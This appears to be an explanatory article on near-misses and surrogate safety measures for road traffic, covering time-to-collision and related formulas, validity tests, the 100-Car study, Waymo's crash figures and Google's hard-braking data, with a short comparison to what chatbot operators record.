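# Near-misses and surrogate safety signals in driving fleets and chatbot deployments

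## What a near-miss is and when it can stand in for harm

A near-miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not, such as a car stopping a metre short of a cyclist. In driving, near-misses are also called near-crashes or close calls. Road-safety researchers have counted them since the 1960s because crashes are rare and crash records arrive late. Such a count is a surrogate safety measure, which means that researchers count events without harm in place of harm itself. Companies that run chatbots also have many records of moments when something may have gone wrong, including users' ratings and automatic warnings about risky conversations. Whether those records can serve the same purpose depends on what makes a near-miss informative.

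### The limits of counting harm

The simplest way to judge a fleet's safety is to count the people harmed in its crashes. For deaths, this takes an enormous amount of driving. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of such a run is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−Fn) when F is very small. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which that run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

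*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied the exact form of this calculation to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Other questions require far more driving. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would have to cover 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles. A safer fleet has fewer deaths to count, so measuring its death rate takes longer.

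One fleet has now driven roughly the 275 million miles required in the simplest version of the problem. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported on 29 October that the total had passed 300 million. That does not settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million miles must include none. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets in the areas it serves. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate rate for them.

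Less severe outcomes are a different matter, because there are enough of them.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | no separate figure | no separate figure | unknown |

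The row for serious injury or death shows about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, a gap too large to be due to chance. These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. In an outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Its president, David Harkey, nevertheless warned that current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that dashboards of totals can make unusual cases and minor incidents seem less important.

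Koopman's objection concerns what totals leave out even when they are correct. Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software because splitting them would weaken the statistics, so a reassuring average could hide a fault introduced in last month's update. The crash data also come too late to inform the decision to release a version. Waymo approves each new version on other evidence, then uses the crash data to check its judgement. The miles that Kalra and Paddock thought no company could drive before release have indeed come from cars already on public streets.

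Human-driven traffic has the same problem on a smaller scale. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Lagging to Leading* that a local road may take years to produce enough crashes to judge its safety reliably. Regions also record crashes by different standards, and many crashes are never recorded. Waymo cites a federal estimate that drivers fail to report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Counts of harm are therefore incomplete. They are also lagging indicators, which are available only after people have been harmed, while leading indicators are available before then.

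### Near-misses and their neighbours

Near-misses are one kind of leading indicator, and they are easy to confuse with hazards. A hazard is a standing condition that can lead to harm, such as a hedge that hides oncoming traffic at a junction. The hedge is a hazard even when no cars are passing. A near-miss requires an encounter, such as one driver pulling out and another having to brake.

A rule violation is a breach of a norm, whether or not it endangers anyone. A driver doing 40 in a 30 zone on an empty road has broken the law without coming near a crash, while two drivers who follow every rule can almost collide at the hedge. A product-quality metric, such as the wait for a robotaxi, measures how well a service gives its customers what they want. A passenger whose car takes a needless detour can fairly complain, but the detour is not a near-miss.

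The same distinctions apply to chatbots. A model's tendency to make up drug doses is a hazard. If a user receives a wrong dose but checks it with a pharmacist before taking the pill, that is a near-miss; if the user takes the pill and falls ill, that is harm. A joke that breaks the operator's rules on crude language is a violation, and a dull poem is a quality problem. All of these may be worth recording, but a single count that combines them is a poor measure of any of them.

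A near-miss could have ended in harm, but nobody observes what would have happened, so every surrogate safety measure has to make an assumption about it. *A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025), a review of ten common measures for one car following another, treats each as a short story about the next few seconds. In the story behind the basic form of time-to-collision, neither road user changes speed or direction, and the measure is the number of seconds until they would collide. In another story, the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The same pair of cars may be safe under one story and seconds from a crash under the other, so whether an event counts as a near-miss depends partly on the measure.

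### The traffic conflict technique

Systematic counting of near-misses on the road began in 1967, when Perkins and Harris, two researchers at General Motors, set out a procedure for observers at junctions to record each time a driver braked or swerved to avoid another vehicle. They called such an event a traffic conflict, and the procedure became known as the traffic conflict technique. It was practical because observers might record dozens of conflicts in a day at a junction that had only a handful of crashes a year.

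An observer who counts brake lights will include drivers who brake out of nervousness and miss those who should have braked but did not. In 1972 Hayward proposed time-to-collision, which is calculated from positions and speeds and does not depend on a visible reaction. The older method continued, and in the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers. According to Li and colleagues, the reasoning behind the guidelines was that conflicts are far more frequent than crashes and that places with many serious conflicts are more prone to crashes. Cameras and roadside sensors later took over much of the observers' work, and sensors inside vehicles extended it beyond the junctions chosen for observation.

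More data made the second claim more important. A camera can record thousands of conflicts in a week, but those observations are irrelevant if conflicts have little to do with crashes.

### Two validity tests

Feng Guo, a researcher at Virginia Tech, and his colleagues proposed two tests for whether near-crashes can be used to study driver distraction. Li and colleagues, including Guo, restate the tests for surrogates in general. The causal test requires that the near-miss and the harm come about in a similar way. The frequency test requires that their frequencies are strongly correlated.

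An invented example can pass both. At each junction in a town, an observer counts how often a driver on the main road brakes hard because a car has pulled out from behind a hedge. Crashes happen when the driver brakes too late. The hedges cause both the hard stops and the crashes by blocking the view, and the junctions with the most hard stops also have the most crashes. If the council cuts the hedges, both numbers fall.

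Suppose the observer counts parking fines instead. Busy districts have more fines and more crashes than quiet ones, so the two counts rise and fall together. Fines therefore pass the frequency test, but they fail the causal test because overstaying at the kerb doesn't lead to a collision. If the council dismissed half its traffic wardens, fines would drop by half and crashes would stay the same, so anyone using fines as a surrogate would wrongly report a large improvement in safety.

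Dividing both counts by the miles driven, as Li and colleagues do in their work on hard braking, removes the crudest coincidences of this sort, but not all of them. Researchers still rely mostly on the frequency test, as the same paper acknowledges, because it needs only a statistical model and two sets of records. The causal test takes expert knowledge and detailed investigation of individual crashes. A surrogate with a published correlation may therefore have passed only the frequency test, and such a correlation is least trustworthy when something changes, such as the road layout, the braking system or the type of driver.

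### Four jobs for a signal

Li and colleagues also describe a long-running debate over whether a surrogate can be valid in general or only for a stated purpose. The distinction matters because people use safety signals for at least four purposes.

Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi has a help button for passengers. Each press can alert staff to one case, so that someone can look through the cameras and intervene. For this purpose, the button has to work quickly and miss few emergencies, but a fair number of false alarms is tolerable if staff have time to check them. The presses can also reveal an unknown type of failure. If three passengers in one week press the button because the car has stopped across a tram line, engineers have learned about a problem they had not thought to look for, even from such a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

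The button is nearly useless for estimating a rate of harm. Estimating it would require a known, stable ratio of presses to injuries, but the number of presses depends on how many passengers have noticed the button, how anxious they are and whether they are asleep. Such a ratio is hard to establish even for near-crashes that trained analysts have identified on video.

Near-miss rates can show which of two systems is safer without anyone knowing the ratio of near-misses to harm, as long as that ratio is the same for both, but it often differs. Suppose fleet A has 1,000 near-misses per million miles and one in 1,000 becomes a crash, while fleet B has 500 and one in 250 becomes a crash. Fleet B has half as many near-misses but twice as many crashes, two per million miles instead of one. A change in how the cars brake or how a company defines a near-miss would be enough to cause such a reversal.

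Other signals are more useful in aggregate than individually. The number of hard stops per mile may be good evidence that one junction is more dangerous than another, but a single hard stop is a poor reason to call the driver, because most hard stops lead to no harm. A claim that a signal "works" is therefore incomplete without the signal's intended use.

### What a chatbot operator records

A chatbot operator typically starts with the user's and the model's messages, along with the time, the account and the model version. Many operators also run safety classifiers, models that score a message or conversation for a category of risk such as self-harm, and store a flag when the score passes a threshold. Some users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The message times show how long a session lasted and when it stopped, and the text or interface may show that the user rephrased a question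 or asked for another answer. How much of this an operator keeps, and for how long, varies with the product and the user's privacy settings. The largest difference from a vehicle is that a car's sensors can register a collision as it occurs, whereas a person who acts on a bad answer usually does so away from the screen. The operator learns of it only through outcome linkage, which means connecting the recorded signal to what later happened to that person.

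## Time-to-collision and other measures of closeness

A vehicle's sensors can record distances and speeds ten times a second. Distance alone does not show how close two road users came to a crash, because a gap of 15 metres is ample in a car park but very short on a motorway. Researchers therefore combine distance with speed to estimate how much time the road users had left before a collision or how hard one of them had to brake.

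### Three formulas

For one car following another, time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap between them divided by the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 15 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time-to-collision (TTC) is 1.5 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the gap never closes, and the TTC is infinite by convention.

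The deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC, is the braking that the follower needs in order to match the leader's speed before touching it. A follower that brakes at a constant rate *a* uses up (closing speed)² ÷ 2*a* of the gap before the speeds are equal. Setting that distance equal to the whole gap gives:

DRAC = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the example this is 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3 m/s². That is firm braking, but well below the 6.8 m/s² that Lu, He and colleagues (2021) take as a car's maximum in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*. Their version of the formula leaves out the 2 and would give 6.7 m/s² for the same two cars, so a DRAC threshold from one paper can be wrong by a factor of two when used with another paper's formula.

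Neither formula suits road users whose paths cross. For them, researchers often use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's lane and the car reaches that spot 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Observers can measure PET only after the encounter, so it can help them judge how safe a crossing is but cannot warn the people using the crossing.

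### The 1.5-second threshold

Counting near-misses requires a cut-off, and the most familiar one for TTC is 1.5 seconds. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that use it, while Lu and colleagues give 1.5 to 3 seconds as the common range. The 1.5-second figure seems to come from roadside observation in Swedish cities in the 1970s, when trained observers classed a conflict as serious if a road user began to brake or swerve with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Later researchers applied this working rule to TTC values that computers calculate from tracks.

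Reaction time helps explain what a TTC value means in practice. Suppose the driver in the example notices the slower car only when the TTC has fallen to 1.5 seconds, and takes another second to start braking. By then the gap is 5 metres, and the car would have to decelerate at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than it can manage. At that closing speed, a driver who has not begun to respond when the TTC reaches 1.5 seconds will probably crash.

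At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the same delay does little harm. A TTC of 1.5 seconds then means a gap of 3 metres, which shrinks to 1 metre while the driver reacts, and braking at 2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. So the danger at the threshold varies with closing speed. Yiru Jiao of Delft University of Technology argues in her *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions, and that researchers therefore need a continuous measure of risk.

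### Where the assumptions fail

TTC assumes steady speed and direction, while DRAC assumes that the leader carries on as before and the follower brakes with no reaction time. PET involves no forecast, but treating a short PET as dangerous assumes that the road users could realistically have arrived at slightly different times. These assumptions are reasonable in many encounters, but it is easy to construct others in which they give the wrong answer.

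If one car follows another on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and the DRAC is zero. By either measure the pair is perfectly safe. But if the leader brakes at 6.8 m/s² and the follower takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 1.6 metres before the follower brakes. Even if the follower then brakes just as hard, the cars collide about a quarter of a second later, with a speed difference of almost 25 km/h.

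The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) handles this case by assuming instead that both cars brake to a halt. It is the distance that would remain between them, allowing for the follower's reaction time, and a negative value means they would crash. For the two motorway cars, it is 5 metres minus the 30 metres that the follower covers while reacting, or −25 metres. However, PICUD is also negative for a great deal of ordinary motorway driving in which nobody makes an emergency stop, because many people follow too closely to avoid a crash if the car ahead made one.

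When paths cross, TTC and PET can each miss a close call that the other catches. If a pedestrian hurries across the road and clears a car's lane half a second before the car passes, the PET of 0.5 seconds records the close call. But if both moved at a steady speed, they were never on a collision course, so TTC was never finite. If the driver instead brakes hard, stops just short of the pedestrian, and sets off again three seconds after the lane is clear, TTC would catch the encounter, but the PET would be more than three seconds, which looks comfortable even though only the emergency stop prevented a crash.

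These measures also do not indicate how bad the crash would have been. A car creeping towards another in a queue at 1 m/s, from one metre away, has a TTC of one second, which is below the usual threshold. A car closing at 20 m/s from 30 metres away has a TTC of 1.5 seconds. By TTC alone, the car in the queue is more urgent, even though the impact energy at 20 m/s would be 400 times as high. DRAC ranks the faster car as more urgent, at 6.7 m/s² compared with 0.5 m/s², because it depends on the square of the closing speed. Some newer measures include severity explicitly by multiplying the probability of a collision by an energy term.

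### Six measures on 85 recorded events

Lu and colleagues compared six measures to see how much such differences matter in real traffic. They used data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people's everyday driving with instruments in their cars and whose database holds 60 crashes and 768 near-misses. They kept only rear-end conflicts in which the driver braked without steering, the braking had a clear start and the radar data were complete, which left 84 near-misses and one crash. An algorithm split these 85 events into a high-risk group of 28, in which drivers braked hardest and most suddenly, and a lower-risk group of 57.

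Lu and colleagues then adjusted each measure until it identified all 28 high-risk events, and counted how many of the other 57 events it also marked as dangerous. They also timed the alarms and added artificial errors to the radar's reading of the closing speed. The last column below shows how much those errors changed the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous events detected.

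| Measure | Assumption about the next few seconds | Lower-risk events marked as dangerous (of 57) | Mean time from first alarm to end of event | Mean shift in F1 score with sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Both cars keep their speed | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 |
| Probabilistic driving risk field | The leader's acceleration varies at random | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 |
| DRAC | The leader keeps its speed, the follower brakes | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 |
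| Critical fuzzy metric | The leader keeps its speed, the follower brakes after a delay | 53 | 10.9 s | 0.009 |
| Proactive fuzzy metric | The leader brakes as hard as possible, the follower brakes after a delay | 54 | 14.6 s | 0.006 |
| PICUD | Both cars brake to a halt | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 |

None of the six separated the two groups well. TTC and the risk field did best, but each marked 78 of the 85 events as dangerous, and only about 36% of those were high-risk. Marking every event as dangerous would have been correct 33% of the time. The results were poor largely because the thresholds had to catch all 28 high-risk events. One of these involved two fast cars with almost the same speed, much like the motorway pair above, and catching it took a TTC threshold of 4.5 seconds, three times the usual one. The DRAC threshold fell to 0.35 m/s², gentler than most drivers' normal braking.

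The measures that allow for sudden braking by the lead vehicle gave the earliest alarms and the most false alarms. For near-misses, time was measured from the alarm to the end of the recording, which includes seconds after the danger had passed, so the times can be used only to rank the measures, not to tell how much warning each gives before a collision. TTC was the most sensitive to sensor errors because it divides by the closing speed, so a small error changes the result greatly when that speed is low. The risk field was five times as stable, but computing it for all the events took 3.2 seconds, compared with a quarter of a millisecond for TTC.

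The experiment also does not show how often each measure would trigger an alarm in ordinary driving, because the analysts who labelled the original data had classed even the "false alarms" as near-misses. Braking defined the high-risk group, and only one event ended in a crash. The comparison therefore shows which measures agree best with hard braking, but not whether any of them rises and falls with the number of crashes.

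### Disagreement between measures

Rear-end conflicts are the simplest case. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) looked for a consensus on how to measure them, on behalf of the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They collected 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022 and varied the settings to produce up to 51 variants. They applied all of these to the same two datasets of cars following other cars along straight roads, one from normal driving on German motorways and the other from collisions and near-misses.

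The outputs were not directly comparable because some were in seconds, some were in metres and some were yes-or-no verdicts. Singh and colleagues converted each output into categories and calculated an agreement index for every pair of measures, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so agreement varied widely from pair to pair.

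Some of that disagreement is harmless, because the 33 include crash rates and measures of jerky driving, which nobody designed to agree with TTC. Still, the result undermines a common defense of new measures, that their output looks sensible on a chosen set of data. With so many measures and so little agreement, a company could probably find a published one that made it look safer than its competitor.

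### Checking an alarm against what happened next

Disagreement alone does not show which measure is wrong. To find out, Yan and colleagues used recorded trips, in which the paths that all the other vehicles followed over the next few seconds are known at each moment. Given those paths, an optimisation program searches for any combination of braking, accelerating and steering, within the limits of the tyres' grip, that would have kept the car under study from hitting the other vehicles. If no such combination exists, the collision has become unavoidable. A good measure should raise an alarm by that moment, and it should raise none on a trip without a collision.

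They tested this on 5,050 simulated trips of 400 metres along a three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash, and compared TTC with two more elaborate measures. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that the other vehicles keep their speed and heading while the car under study tries to avoid a collision. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that one other vehicle moves in the most dangerous way it can and that the car under study makes the best possible response.

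MPrISM detected the largest share of the dangerous moments, but its alarms were generally wrong more often. PCM detected more than TTC at a similar rate of false alarms. TTC performed worst overall, and two crashes show why. In one, another vehicle cut in from the next lane. TTC considers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so it could not be calculated until too late. In the other, two vehicles moved into the same lane at once, and the one in front was faster, which made the TTC infinite. PCM and MPrISM also missed this crash, MPrISM because it represents each vehicle as a single circle, which fits a car's shape poorly. MPrISM also raised a false alarm during normal overtaking because, in the worst case, the driver in the next lane could have swerved across.

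Yan and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure depends on its use. A system that guards an automated car in real time should miss as little as possible, which favours MPrISM, while an assessment of a car's safety on the road needs alarms that are usually right, which favours PCM. Their test treats every alarm on a trip without a collision as an error, so it penalises a measure for correctly detecting a near-miss. The researchers acknowledge this objection and reply that near-misses are too hard to define objectively. The test can therefore show whether a measure detects crashes in time, but not whether it counts near-misses correctly.

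### Measures learned from ordinary driving

All the measures so far start with a rule chosen in advance. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), which is based on the distances people normally keep, as learned from records of everyday driving. It scores an encounter by how unusual its distance is.

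A neural network receives the context of an encounter, such as the speeds and directions of the two road users and, in fuller versions, conditions like weather and lighting. From this it estimates the probability distribution of the spacing between road users in that context. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen encounter in the same context has a larger spacing than the one observed. The chance that *n* such encounters all have a larger spacing is *pⁿ*. The score depends on the value of *n* at which that chance falls to one half:

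score = log₁₀ (ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*)

At the median spacing, *p* is 0.5 and the score is 0. If only one encounter in a thousand is tighter, *p* is 0.999, *n* is about 693 and the score is about 2.8. A collision, where the spacing is zero, gives an infinite score. The score always compares encounters in the same context, so the two cars 5 metres apart at 30 m/s no longer look safe. Few drivers leave so little room at that speed, whatever the closing speed.

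Training requires no crash records or labels for dangerous moments, so the network can learn from far more data than a supervised model could. Jiao and colleagues tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. The simplest version, which uses only the road users' current motion, reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9. This figure summarises how many dangerous moments a measure detects and how often its alarms are right, across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Half of the warnings came at least 2.6 seconds ahead. Adding more context improved the results further. The researchers report better accuracy and earlier warnings than existing measures in rear-end, merging and turning conflicts, although the network did not do better in every comparison.

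GSSM still assumes that, in a given context, less space always means more risk, and that dangerous encounters are extreme versions of normal ones. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that rare arrangements of cars can be safe and common ones hazardous. For instance, a model trained on a road where everyone tailgates would give tailgating a low risk score because it is normal there.

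Their alternative brings crashes and near-crashes back into the training without requiring a numerical risk for every moment. The model learns from pairs of moments in which one is evidently more dangerous. A moment just before a crash is ranked as more dangerous than one several seconds earlier, and a moment from a near-crash as more dangerous than one from an uneventful drive. A physical calculation supplies more pairs by altering a recorded situation to make it more or less risky. If the model gives two moments the scores *R₁* and *R₂*, the estimated probability that the first is more dangerous is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*R₂* − *R₁*)), and training adjusts the scores until they fit the known orderings. On two sets of naturalistic driving data, the new scores gave earlier and more precise warnings than a selection of existing measures.

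This ties the score more closely to actual crashes, but makes it depend on rare events again. The learned measures are also harder to inspect. Anyone can check a TTC of 1.5 seconds from the distance between two vehicles and their speeds, whereas a GSSM score of 2.8 depends on the drivers, roads and countries in the training data.

### Automated vehicles and objects they do not perceive

An automated car continuously measures the gaps around it in order to drive, so a fleet can calculate TTC for every encounter on every trip. But a given TTC may not mean the same thing for an automated car as for a human driver. In the example at the start of this section, a driver who took a second to react at a TTC of 1.5 seconds would have had to brake at an impossible 10 m/s². A computer that began braking after 0.3 seconds would need only 4.2 m/s². Any ratio of near-misses to crashes established for human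 drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated fleet.

One response is to include the driver's behavior in the measure. *PRISMA* (2023) describes a method that simulates many ways a traffic situation could continue and estimates the probability of a crash or near-miss within, say, the next 10 seconds. The simulation can include a model of the automated driving system to account for what that system would do. The result is only as accurate as this model, which will omit faults the developers don't know about.

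The most serious of these are faults of perception. To calculate a TTC, the car's software must first recognise that something is there and estimate its position and speed. If it fails to detect a cyclist, it can't calculate a TTC, and the car may pass within centimetres while recording an uneventful trip. If a software update causes a fleet to overlook one cyclist in fifty, the close passes of those cyclists disappear from the data, and the number of recorded near-misses can fall even though the fleet has become more dangerous.

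Researchers studying these measures mostly set this problem aside. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a shorter account of the work on unavoidable collisions, Yan, Feng and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the car perceives every other vehicle perfectly. Lu and colleagues dropped 13 near-misses because the radar data on the car ahead were incomplete, and Jiao and colleagues left out events in which the sensors had not recorded the object involved. These exclusions were sensible, since nobody can calculate a measure without its inputs, but they mean that the published accuracy figures apply only to encounters the sensors captured.

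To find the others, an operator needs information beyond the software's own list of objects. It can run stored camera and laser data through a slower, more accurate model, which helps if the sensors registered the cyclist but the software failed to recognise them. It can also use equipment outside the car, such as the roadside system at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which tracked every vehicle ten times a second. Yan and colleagues applied their method to a real crash there, in which the system recorded a car entering without giving way. Such a system does not depend on what either car perceived, but it covers only the roundabout.

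## Hard braking and close-call detection from vehicle telemetry

Hard braking is much easier to record than time-to-collision because it requires only the car's own speed, without detecting anything around it. An ordinary car connected to a phone can supply the data. But speed data show only that the driver braked, so finding the close calls among the hard stops takes further work.

### From speed trace to labelled event

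Detection starts with a trace, a series of sensor readings over time. A car that slows from 14 m/s to 10.5 m/s in one second decelerates at 3.5 m/s². Software compares each deceleration value with a threshold, often 3 m/s², and stores a candidate event when the value exceeds it. An analyst or a trained model then examines video from the surrounding seconds and labels the event as, for example, a near-crash, ordinary braking or a sensor error.

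The number of hard-braking events counted depends on choices such as how often the software reads the car's speed. Suppose a driver brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, slowing the car by 2 m/s. Software that reads the speed ten times a second will register the full 5 m/s², but software that reads it once a second may calculate an average of only 2 m/s² and record no event.

A low braking threshold also captures ordinary stops. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 32 metres, about what a driver might do after noticing a red light a little late. A higher threshold would exclude many such stops, but it would also miss close calls in which the driver swerved or braked only moderately. Reviewers can discard false candidates later, so missed events are the harder error to correct, because the software never stored them.

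### The 100-Car study

The 100-Car study supplied the rear-end conflicts for the comparison of six measures. In the early 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, accelerometers and five cameras, and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months. Most drivers used their own cars, and nobody gave them special instructions. They could press a button to mark anything unusual.

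Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) recorded driving continuously for *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* and searched the recordings for events afterwards. They tuned the search thresholds with a sensitivity analysis, varying them to see how the results changed. If a threshold worked badly, they could change it and search the same recordings again. A fleet that keeps only the clips around hard stops can't go back to find events that its threshold missed.

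A near-crash was a conflict that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. As a guide, this meant braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or steering hard enough to produce 0.4 g of lateral acceleration. Conflicts that needed a milder response counted as incidents. Reviewers used their own judgement along with the sensor data to tell the two apart.

*An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, reports 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents in about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving. The crashes included any physical contact, even with a kerb, and the police had reports of only 15 of them, according to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005). Thirteen crashes had incomplete data, some because they happened in the first 90 seconds of a trip, while the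 recording computer was starting up. That left 69 for full analysis. The later database that Lu and colleagues used has slightly different totals.

The mix of events changes with severity.

| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the vehicle ahead | 15 (22%) | 380 (50%) | 5,783 (70%) |
| With the vehicle behind | 12 (17%) | 70 (9%) | 766 (9%) |
| Single vehicle | 24 (35%) | 48 (6%) | 191 (2%) |
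| All others | 18 (26%) | 263 (35%) | 1,555 (19%) |
| Total | 69 | 761 | 8,295 |

Conflicts with the vehicle ahead account for most of the incidents but fewer than a quarter of the crashes. Single-vehicle events, such as running off the road, make up a larger share of the crashes than of the incidents, although 18 of the 24 single-vehicle crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes. A system that detects only hard braking will therefore collect a lot of data on queues of traffic but little on drivers who drift off the road.

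Hard-braking detection will also miss drivers who never see the danger. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in only 5 of 14 crashes. The definition explains part of this gap, because an event counted as a near-crash only if it included an evasive manoeuvre. Still, an inattentive driver who avoids a collision by luck leaves an ordinary speed trace, without the impact that a crash would leave in the accelerometer data.

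The 100-Car team used a separate label, "proximity conflict", for cases in which road users come extraordinarily close and nobody reacts because someone is unaware of the danger. An analyst can recognise a proximity conflict on video, but a braking threshold alone would not select the clip.

### Google's hard-braking data

Google's study of hard braking identified candidate events but did not confirm that they were close calls. Li and colleagues used September 2025 data from Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's display. The software derived deceleration from wheel speed while drivers were using navigation. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold as 3 m/s² and describes each event as an evasive manoeuvre. The dataset holds anonymised totals for each stretch of road and no video, so nobody could check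 why a driver had braked.

Most of these events were probably not near-crashes as the 100-Car study defined them. They averaged about 0.03 per mile on local roads in California, or one every 33 miles, and about 0.003 per mile on motorways, or one every 330 miles. Drivers in the 100-Car study had a near-crash roughly every 2,600 miles. Differences in cars, roads and decades are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

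Li and colleagues matched the braking data with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. They found hard braking on 18 times as many segments as had reported crashes, which is their main evidence that braking data can fill gaps in the crash record. This figure seems to compare one month of braking with one month of crashes. Over the full decade, the segments averaged more than ten crashes each, so few would lack a reported crash.

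To find out whether the two go together, the researchers used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. The model has this form:

expected crashes = miles driven on the segment × e^(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature of the segment, such as its braking rate, its road type or whether it has a ramp, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with crashes when the others are held constant. The model has to compare similar roads as well as adjust for miles driven, because Californian motorways have about a tenth as much hard braking per mile as local roads, but their crash rate is only a third lower.

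### The size of the association

The coefficient for the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically significant. Li and colleagues say their results come from a regression on the logarithm of the braking rate. If they used the natural logarithm, doubling the braking rate multiplies the expected crash rate by 2 raised to the power of the coefficient. The expected crash rate would then rise by about 17% in Virginia (2^0.23) and about 1.4% in California (2^0.02).

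These percentages depend on the base of the logarithm, which Li and colleagues do not state. With base 10, the increases would be about 7% and 0.6%. They also do not explain how the regression handled segments with no hard braking, for which the logarithm is undefined. Their discussion treats a road-type coefficient of 1 as meaning no difference, but in their equation a coefficient of 0 means that. The percentages are therefore provisional, but Virginia's coefficient is roughly ten times California's whatever the base. The researchers suggest this gap may reflect differences in traffic, roads and driving habits.

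With 100,000 segments, even a very weak association can be statistically significant. In California, a segment with a ramp had about 3.5 times the crash rate of an otherwise similar segment without one. If the model's logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in braking was associated with only about 5% more crashes. Someone who already had a map of the ramps would learn little more from the Californian braking data, at least according to this model.

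Ramps cause both hard braking and crashes, so a model that adjusts for ramps removes part of the connection that makes braking informative. When Li and colleagues sorted the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate, without the other adjustments, crash rates rose fairly steadily from group to group. The exception was that segments with no recorded braking had slightly more crashes than those with very little. The researchers' explanation is that too few cars with the software had used those roads for a hard stop to show up. A road agency that wants a list of places to inspect may care more about the unadjusted pattern than about the adjusted coefficient.

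Arora and Li's case study is a merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where traffic enters Highway 101 from Highway 880 while other traffic exits within about 100 metres. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, about one every six weeks. Its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for Californian motorways and among the top 1% of all road segments in the state. They present the merge as a dangerous place that braking data could have identified without a decade of crash reports.

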